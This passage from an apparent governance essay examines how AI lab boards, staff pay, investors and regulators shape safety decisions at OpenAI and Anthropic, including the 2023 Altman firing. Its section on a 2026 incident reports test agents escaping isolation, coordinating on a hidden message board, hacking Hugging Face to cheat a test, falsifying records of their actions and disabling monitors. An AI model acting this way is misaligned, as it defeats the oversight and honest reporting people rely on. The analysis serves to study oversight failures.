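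Owning shares also gives employees a reason to want the company to take more risk. Someone who earns only a salary may lose her job if a gamble fails and benefits little if it succeeds, whereas a shareholder gets part of the gains. Those gains can be very large. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, nearly 600 employees made more than $100 million each from their stock options, according to an estimate in *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

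The Harvard chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and a three-year award would hardly influence someone whose work might cause harm in ten years. The chapter also considers paying staff in cash and raising the money with unusual bonds. One type needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals, and another turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes everyone else's stake. Both would make abandoning the mission expensive for the people pushing for it, but the company would need to find enough investors willing to accept lower returns. The chapter concludes that citizens who believe AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

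The claim about employees is weaker than the valuations suggest, because some employees want to go slower. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Safety researchers may not be typical of all staff, but many of them presumably own shares too.

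Marks gave two reasons why companies continue anyway: commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers. The second would remain even if nobody at Anthropic owned shares, so changing how the company pays people would not remove it. Trustees with no money at stake could still approve a dangerous project because they feared what a rival would do with the same technology.

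### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, compared the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' actions and found that all three favoured money when it conflicted with their missions. Their structures differ, and OpenAI's has changed twice, from a nonprofit to a hybrid that capped investors' returns and then to a public benefit corporation. If legal structure had much influence, the three companies should behave differently from one another.

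She attributes this mainly to the cost of training and running models. Even after rapid growth, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *Coming Soon*, a preview of her report, Lévesque (2026) adds that going public will weaken the incentive to put the mission first, although it will also let activists buy shares and use the stricter accountability rules for listed companies. These rules look more promising than shareholder activism, since most of Meta's ordinary shareholders voted against the AI proposals in May.

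Military work shows a similar pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The four companies include one under a foundation, one with a trust and one that a single founder controls.

Three companies are a small sample, however, and they compete for the same customers and researchers. Without a similar company that faced less competition, it is hard to tell whether a structure had no effect or delayed the result. Alphabet also complicates the explanation because it can fund much of its AI with profits from its other businesses. If it behaves like companies that must keep raising money, competition probably matters more than dependence on investors.

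### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the "MisAnthropic" statement. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* counts more than 1,000 signers. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that one of them is Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory of amoral drift. Other signers want AI to advance faster.

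The best evidence for the charge is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2023 version, the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this could have forced Anthropic to pause while its competitors carried on. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not.

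There is a reasonable case for Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind without making the world much safer. But the Center for AI Safety warned in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* that each loosened commitment speeds up the race, which gives every company a reason to loosen the next one. Anthropic made the promise for exactly the situation in which keeping it would hurt the company, so this episode supports the argument against self-governance better than any complaint about the company's motives.

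Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Two months earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), reporters had asked what AI companies stood to gain from their warnings, and a spokesperson had said that Anthropic had called for regulation for several years. As trading opened, Dario Amodei said that avoiding the dangers "depends on the choices made by the people building AI", a dependence that supporters of outside rules want to reduce.

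### When laboratories do refuse

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training, testing and release of its latest model after its agents behaved unexpectedly. Toner called this a good decision in an interview reported in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed a training run, and it went to court rather than remove some of its restrictions on military use. Zico Kolter says OpenAI's safety committee has obtained delays too. These cases refute the claim that internal governance gives way whenever safety is expensive.

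These cases are weaker evidence about boards. Only the delays that Kolter described are known to have come from a board-level body. OpenAI's pause also followed embarrassing incidents, when continuing might have harmed the company more than stopping. Experts told the Associated Press that calls for caution might appeal to investors before a share offering, in which case some refusals were less of a sacrifice than they seem.

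Toner and McCauley made the more careful claim that self-governance cannot *reliably* withstand the pressure. Suppose five laboratories each face ten decisions a year in which the safe choice is expensive, and each board gets nine out of ten right. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all fifty go well is about half a per cent. Most mistakes would not cause a disaster, but boards that are usually right could still be too unreliable for the few decisions that matter most.

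Regulators make mistakes too. If a regulator caught nine in ten of the errors boards missed, the error rate would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and the chance of a year without an error would rise to about 60%. A regulator working alone with the boards' original error rate would do no better than they did. The argument shows that boards are insufficient, but not that we should abolish them or stop improving them. Toner wants different structures and more people involved. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, a legal scholar at UCLA, similarly argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers", according to the abstract on LexBlog.

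### What regulators can see and do

Today directors are better placed than officials to discover a problem. They can ask for any test result, while a regulator sees mostly what the law requires companies to hand over. Fortune (2026) points out that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies. Outside testing organisations have some too, but the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic's leaders fund most of the safety field, which could discourage criticism. In SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner says companies should disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim. A regulator with access to several laboratories could notice that one had skipped a test the others considered essential, which a single company's directors might never learn.

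Officials are also likely to act more slowly. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release at a meeting. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could stop a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk and prove no milder measure would work. Even then, the order would expire after 45 days, according to Rob Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. The draft would also take away the states' power to halt a dangerous model. Officials would find such a bill very hard to use in an emergency, even if the company that wrote it sincerely wanted regulation.

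Another obstacle is a lack of political will. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax" and sees no need for new rules. Companies can spend on elections, so the financial pressure that weakens boards may reach legislators too. Toner said the industry's attempt to defeat candidates who favoured regulation in the 2026 midterms had not worked very well.

The better reason for outside rules is that they bind competitors. If every laboratory had to pass the same biology test before a release, a cautious board would no longer lose customers to a domestic rival that skipped it. Officials could set such a rule months in advance, so they would not have to act quickly on the day of a launch. Writing it in time would still be difficult. *The AI power paradox*, an essay on the website of DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, warned that AI's complexity and speed would make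 it almost impossible for governments to produce relevant rules at a reasonable pace. American rules would also not bind Chinese developers, so some competitive pressure would remain.

### Rules that depend on a board

People inside the company still have to carry out outside rules. A law can require a laboratory to test for dangerous capabilities, but someone has to give the testers enough time, act on a bad result and replace an executive who hides it. Leo Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, considers regulation essential and also asks how corporate governance should adapt to AI. Montagnani and Passador (2026), who study directors' role in complying with the European Union's AI Act, propose a duty of "AI due care" that includes understanding the technology. On this view, regulation makes a competent board more necessary, because a board that doesn't understand a rule may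 only complete the paperwork it requires.

When OpenAI restructured, for example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from the company, and Not For Private Gain considers the mission-only rule for safety decisions the most important. But OpenAI's directors apply that rule, usually in private. If the directors apply it badly, the attorneys general can go to court only after they find out.

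## Does the board learn what happens inside the laboratory?

Officials can't act on a safety failure until they find out about it, and directors often have the same problem. A director can ask for any document in the company, but only if she knows it exists. Most of what she reads comes from executives, who depend on reports from their staff and monitoring software.

News of a dangerous model can fail to reach the board in three ways. Executives may withhold it. Staff may fail to report it, often because they don't see why it matters. Or nobody may know, because no person or program was watching the model. A more honest chief executive would withhold less, but the board still wouldn't learn what happened in a test that nobody monitored.

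### Disputes at OpenAI before November 2023

Helen Toner, who voted to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, has given the best-known account of executives withholding information from a laboratory's board. In May 2024 she told The TED AI Show podcast that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. She said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes worked.

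*The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, gives an example of the last complaint. In late 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contested features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

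Altman replied that he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection. Two of the directors who replaced the old board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. OpenAI said that Altman owned the fund temporarily so that it could be set up quickly, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. He gave up ownership in 2024.

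The reply about ChatGPT is fairly persuasive. Hardly anyone expected the product to matter so much, and an executive who misjudges what directors want to know is not necessarily hiding anything. Failing to tell directors about the fund is harder to excuse, because they can't manage a possible conflict of interest they haven't heard about. The joint safety board's approvals are the most worrying case, because Toner discovered the discrepancy only by asking for documents, and most directors would probably have accepted the chief executive's word.

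Some of the allegations concerned what Altman told directors about one another. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he allegedly gave one director the false impression that Tasha McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Ilya Sutskever, both chief scientist and a director, reportedly compiled a list of 20 occasions when he thought Altman had misled executives. Few boards include a senior researcher who can compile such a list.

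A later investigation found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. But The Washington Post reported, as Transformer notes, that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Altman was already back as chief executive, so employees who came forward would have had no assurance that he wouldn't learn their names.

### The Hugging Face incident, step by step

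In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. This was a loss-of-control incident, in which agents act outside the limits their developer set and the developer does not stop them in time. OpenAI had warning signs for about eight weeks before it understood what had happened. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

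| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
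| 5 July | Agents had crashed an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took the service offline and closed the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | The leaders in charge still did not grasp that agents had been communicating | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
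| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI found matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement the next day |

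This can happen without any executive hiding anything. The team that saw the agents in May knew the most important fact, that supposedly isolated agents could reach the internet and each other. OpenAI has not explained why that information went no further. Perhaps the team told a manager who thought it was a minor bug, or perhaps nobody had told the team which discoveries they had to report.

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand, though its consequences were serious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on this alert. Agents are supposed to attack things in a hacking test, so strange network activity may have looked like part of the exercise. Someone who also knew about the unauthorised internet access in May would have had more reason to stop the test.

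The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders dealing with the crashed service did not. Those leaders treated the crash as an ordinary security problem. They reported the software flaw to its vendor, repaired the service and let the tests resume within two days. The repair happened to erase the message board, and the agents built another the day after the tests restarted.

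From 8 July the main problem was that nobody was monitoring the tests. OpenAI had programs that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and flag signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A director who heard in June that OpenAI monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding agents would probably have felt reassured. She would have needed to ask which activities were not monitored, and why a hacking test with reduced safeguards was among them.

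Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after staff accidentally left them in environments that were not isolated. It describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious. It also quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while." Some staff evidently saw a pattern, but the quote does not show whether any director did.

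### When the safety committee found out

OpenAI has not disclosed when it first told the Safety and Security Committee about any of this. On 24 July, three days after the public announcement, a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", as Fortune (2026) reported. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes or played any part in the decisions that preceded the attack.

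The technical report describes regular briefings to executive leadership once OpenAI understood the scale of the incident. The committee's members quite possibly learned about the incident only days before the public did. They might even have learned on the same day, but no public source establishes the date.

The committee's formal rights would not have helped much. Its chair, Zico Kolter, receives whatever the company's directors receive, but executives can't report a problem they don't know about. The committee also sees models mainly when OpenAI wants to release them. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch review would have brought it to the committee's attention.

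A director's best opportunity to intervene was probably between 5 and 7 July. By then the company knew that agents had seized administrator control of an internal service, and someone had to decide whether to restart the tests. A committee member who heard about this could have asked how long the agents had held that control, what they had used it for and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. Looking for the answers might have led the company to the team that saw the agents in May. The search might also have failed, since the people running the response didn't find the answers in the two days they had.

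### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to study what the agents had done. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice when they had further questions.

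METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. This is troubling for a board because staff would normally use those records to reconstruct an incident.

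The investigation revealed much less about what people did. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sighting in May. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. METR could therefore explain how an agent came to join an attack, but not why a warning stayed within one team or who approved the restart. A director who wanted to know whether managers had failed would have needed a different investigation.

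OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing missing was important to its conclusions. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its staff worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions about editing and redaction, but they stood by their findings. Their worry was sensible, because companies that allow these investigations voluntarily can stop doing so.

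### Three dismissals in the autumn

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. On 8 October they published a letter about their dismissals.

They addressed the letter to OpenAI's directors and the Safety and Security Committee, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. In it, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let safety staff keep talking to outside researchers.

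According to Korbak, a manager told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Talking to METR was my job." *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing company secrets. The stated reason for firing Wang was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked.

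OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and said they were finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the firings to METR or the incident.

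Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and employers often have legal and ethical reasons to keep personnel matters private. But Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI gave them almost no specifics either, which is harder to justify.

OpenAI's directors are in a better position to judge. The letter claims that the three dealt with outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The directors know whether they had those discussions. They can also ask for the investigation file and interview the three former employees, which would be worth a safety committee's time even if it confirmed the company's account. But the public reply came from research leaders, and nobody outside knows what the board has done.

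Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make directors less well informed. Safety engineers at OpenAI now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over the handling of information, but not exactly what they did. An engineer who isn't sure whether she is allowed to talk to a committee member is safest saying nothing. The former employees asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside organisations, so that nobody would have to guess. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary on the firings, pointed out that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He thinks the company will have to win back employees' confidence through actions that require sacrifice or are otherwise credible.

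Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says he wrote a memo about protecting the company's secrets from spies and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing it (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI reportedly fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. If his account of the warning is accurate, the company punished an employee for telling the board about a risk it was responsible for overseeing.

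### Ways around the executives

Regular private meetings with safety staff are the simplest remedy. They would have worked well for the disputes before 2023, since the employee in the hallway needed only a chance to talk to a director. They are less reliable when staff don't understand what they have seen. A committee member who met the head of safety in June 2026 might have heard nothing about the message board, because the team that saw it may not have told the head of safety. Directors would do better to meet people at several levels and ask what has surprised them lately rather than whether they have concerns.

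OpenAI has since made it less obvious whom directors should meet, by splitting up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moving work on biology and cybersecurity into the groups that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the argument in favour, which is that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers can act on them. The change may well improve the engineering, but it leaves directors without a single team that sees every kind of danger and has no product to ship.

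California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting a catastrophic danger. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. These rules improve on the review of Altman's conduct, which reportedly offered no confidentiality. But if someone had filed a report on 27 June 2026, the company could have waited until well after the attack to tell the board and still met the quarterly deadline. An employee must also believe that the danger is serious enough to report, and apparently nobody at OpenAI thought that about the message board.

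Auditors hired by the board could fill some of the gaps METR had to leave. The board would choose the dates and could have the auditors examine managers' conduct, and directors would receive a full report before anyone removed sensitive material for publication. An internal audit team could also do some of this work. On 12 September Altman promised wider access for outside evaluators, following Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If executives sign the contracts, set the scope and decide on renewal, the evaluators will have the same worry about being invited back that METR described. OpenAI could reduce that worry fairly easily by giving the Safety and Security Committee the power to hire and dismiss the evaluators.

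An auditor still needs cooperation from the staff, because an investigator with six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts depends on someone inside who knows where to look. At OpenAI that person was Korbak, and his successor will probably be more careful about what they volunteer.

Mandatory notices to directors are the remedy that best fits the Hugging Face incident, because they don't require anyone to judge how important an event is. If OpenAI had been required to notify the committee's chair within 24 hours whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, the committee would have heard in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. A second rule could require the chair's consent to restart any test that staff had stopped because of an agent's behaviour. That rule would have applied on 7 July.

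The rule could produce too many notices. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 known incidents, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. A part-time director who received a technical notice about each one might soon stop reading them, and the committee appears to have no analysts to sort them. The rule would also need a precise trigger, because a manager who didn't want to disturb the chair could otherwise describe an escape as a configuration error.

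OpenAI's reforms so far mostly concern the levels below the board. It has introduced clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules address the mistakes of May and June more directly than anything a board could do, because a director could never act within 30 minutes. OpenAI's published description does not mention telling directors, although OpenAI could easily add their committee to the list of people who receive severe alerts.

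### Models that are harder to monitor

The board can't use any of these channels to learn something the company doesn't know. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, which closes the gap that mattered most in July. But this monitoring works only if a model writes down its reasoning and what it writes reflects what it is doing.

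OpenAI's findings suggest that monitoring is becoming less dependable. In October 2026 it reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A month later OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

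Directors can't solve this technical problem, but they can ask for more useful information than a list of incidents. One useful figure is the share of the company's AI activity that has no monitoring. Another is the share of test violations planted by staff that the monitors catch. Without the second figure, a board could mistake a fall in reported incidents for good news when the monitors were missing more of them.

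## Can a board's decision hold against executives, staff and investors?

A well-informed board must also be able to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the votes and the legal authority to do so, but five days later they reinstated him, and most of them gave up their seats.

### Five days in November

On the morning of Friday 17 November, the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president, who chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The account below mostly follows *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), in which two Harvard legal scholars pieced together the following days from press reports.

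At noon Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman was not on the call. The only reason the four gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive while it looked for a permanent one. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the operating company and had committed up to $13 billion, found out only minutes before the public.

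Brockman quit within hours, Giles reported in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (2023). Three more people left that day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Over the weekend Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI and its new leaders, but privately it pressed the board to bring Altman back. Thrive Capital, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers also pressed the board to reinstate him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that "[t]he destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

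On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. They told staff in a memo that firing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, along with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. That left three directors defending the decision.

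The board gave in on Wednesday 22 November. Altman became chief executive again, though at first without a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. The old board did get something in return, because the new directors promised an investigation.

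### The memos, the review and the trial

Much of the evidence behind the firing became public only later. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had interviewed more than 100 people, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The reporters described about seventy pages of Slack messages that Sutskever had gathered to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent the pages to the other directors as disappearing messages.

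The reporters also drew on notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out that both men later founded their own AI companies. They therefore have an interest in how people see Altman, although both wrote their complaints while still working for him. Mowshowitz judged the New Yorker article mostly fair but thought its framing sometimes made ordinary things look suspicious.

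When Altman became chief executive, he privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both thought it necessary. All three confirmed this, though Brockman called it informal. The directors were alarmed when they found out, because their chief executive had in effect appointed a second board. The agreement was useless by November 2023, because Sutskever wanted Altman out but Brockman opposed his removal and resigned in protest.

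After the firing, the directors pressed Altman on a call to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him saying, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying it but has not denied it.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the promised investigation. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety, and their findings did not require Altman's removal. OpenAI published a short summary but never a full report. Altman told The New Yorker that, as far as he knew, every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie." Some directors told the magazine's reporters that doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

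OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep parts of the findings private, such as protecting witnesses. But without a report, nobody outside can tell which allegations the lawyers examined. Mowshowitz thinks Taylor and Summers limited the lawyers to possible crimes. The conclusion also sets a low standard. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer believes what he tells it, so the review could be correct without showing that the old directors were wrong.

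Some of the allegations also came up in Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, to which he had given $38 million in its early years. He asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust, end the for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026) and remove Altman (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At the trial in Oakland, former directors testified that Altman had misled them (Gioino, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026), and several witnesses called him untruthful (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI*).

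After three weeks of evidence and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lead lawyer responded with one word, "Appeal", according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*.

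OpenAI's victory over Musk in court doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jurors never reached the merits of Musk's complaint. They also weren't deciding the former directors' complaint. But the former directors repeated their account under oath, where opposing lawyers could challenge it, so their testimony is somewhat stronger evidence than their earlier interviews.

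### Legal power and bargaining power

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had about as strong a legal position as a board can have. They chose their own successors, and no investor could remove them. The company had also told every investor in writing to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Bargaining power depends on what each side has left if the talks fail. The directors would have been left with a new chief executive and about 70 employees. The other 700 expected jobs at Microsoft, working for Altman again. Microsoft stood to lose much of its investment, but it would have hired most of the people who made that investment valuable.

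The directors probably gave in because OpenAI's collapse would not have ended its work. The same people would have continued it at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to OpenAI's mission. One director had said that losing the company might be acceptable, and a nonprofit devoted to safety could reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one if closing it would end the dangerous work.

Employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell some of their shares. The sale went ahead three months later, at nearly three times the previous year's valuation. Shares worth $1 million at the new price would have been worth about $360,000 at the old one, and possibly nothing if the staff had left. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees in this position superstakeholders.

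Staff pressure can also restrain executives. Years before the board fired Altman in 2023, OpenAI's leaders discussed getting governments to bid against one another for its technology. They dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting, according to people The New Yorker interviewed. In 2023, staff pressure helped Altman because nearly all the staff took his side.

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft made the threat to leave believable. If Microsoft hadn't been ready to hire the whole team, 700 people would have had to look for work separately, and many might have stayed. Microsoft also supplied the servers that OpenAI needed. OpenAI had depended on Microsoft since Microsoft first invested in 2019. Amodei had asked Altman to protect the charter's promise to help a safer rival that was close to building AGI, and Altman had agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a clause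 that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman says he doesn't remember the confrontation that followed.

The directors made things worse by not explaining their decision. Employees were given only a one-line accusation, with no examples, against a leader they knew. The directors had seventy pages of examples, but publishing them would have exposed Sutskever and perhaps others. Fortune (2025) reports that Murati had also questioned whether Altman was suitable for the job. The staff might have split if she and Sutskever had said so openly that Friday, but both signed the letter calling for his return.

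The board also had no successor whom the staff would follow. Murati lasted two days, and Shear, an outsider, lasted three. Under ordinary board practice, a successor would already have agreed to take over and would have known why. That person could have called Microsoft's chief executive on Friday afternoon with a plan.

Microsoft's offer was probably decisive, but the silence and the lack of a successor were easier to fix. A board that had fixed both would at least have had a case to put to its staff before they signed anything.

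### The directors' defence and their critics

The directors' main defence is that a board can't supervise an executive whose word it can't trust, particularly one who had failed to tell it about matters as important as his ownership of a fund named after the company. Their duty was to the mission, not to investors.

The directors' secrecy was also defensible. If they had consulted Microsoft or senior managers first, Altman would probably have found out and organised against them before the vote. He organised quickly afterwards, running what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco, and his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

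Fried and Reiter argue that the directors nearly wiped out the investors and also damaged the mission they were trying to protect. Altman stayed, while most of the old board left, and Sutskever and Murati later started competing companies. Fried told Gioino that he doesn't consider the directors bad people, but that they achieved "the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". He and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by people with money at risk would have let this happen.

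Their criticism of how the board carried out the firing is fair. It is harder to show that the attempt made OpenAI less safe, because nobody knows what would have happened if the board had kept Altman. Amodei and several colleagues had already left to found Anthropic in 2020, without any boardroom crisis, so Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter also accept that the directors may have had motives other than safety. If the directors fired Altman mainly because he had misled them, they weren't necessarily trying to make the company more cautious, and the later departures are a poor measure of whether they were right.

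### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

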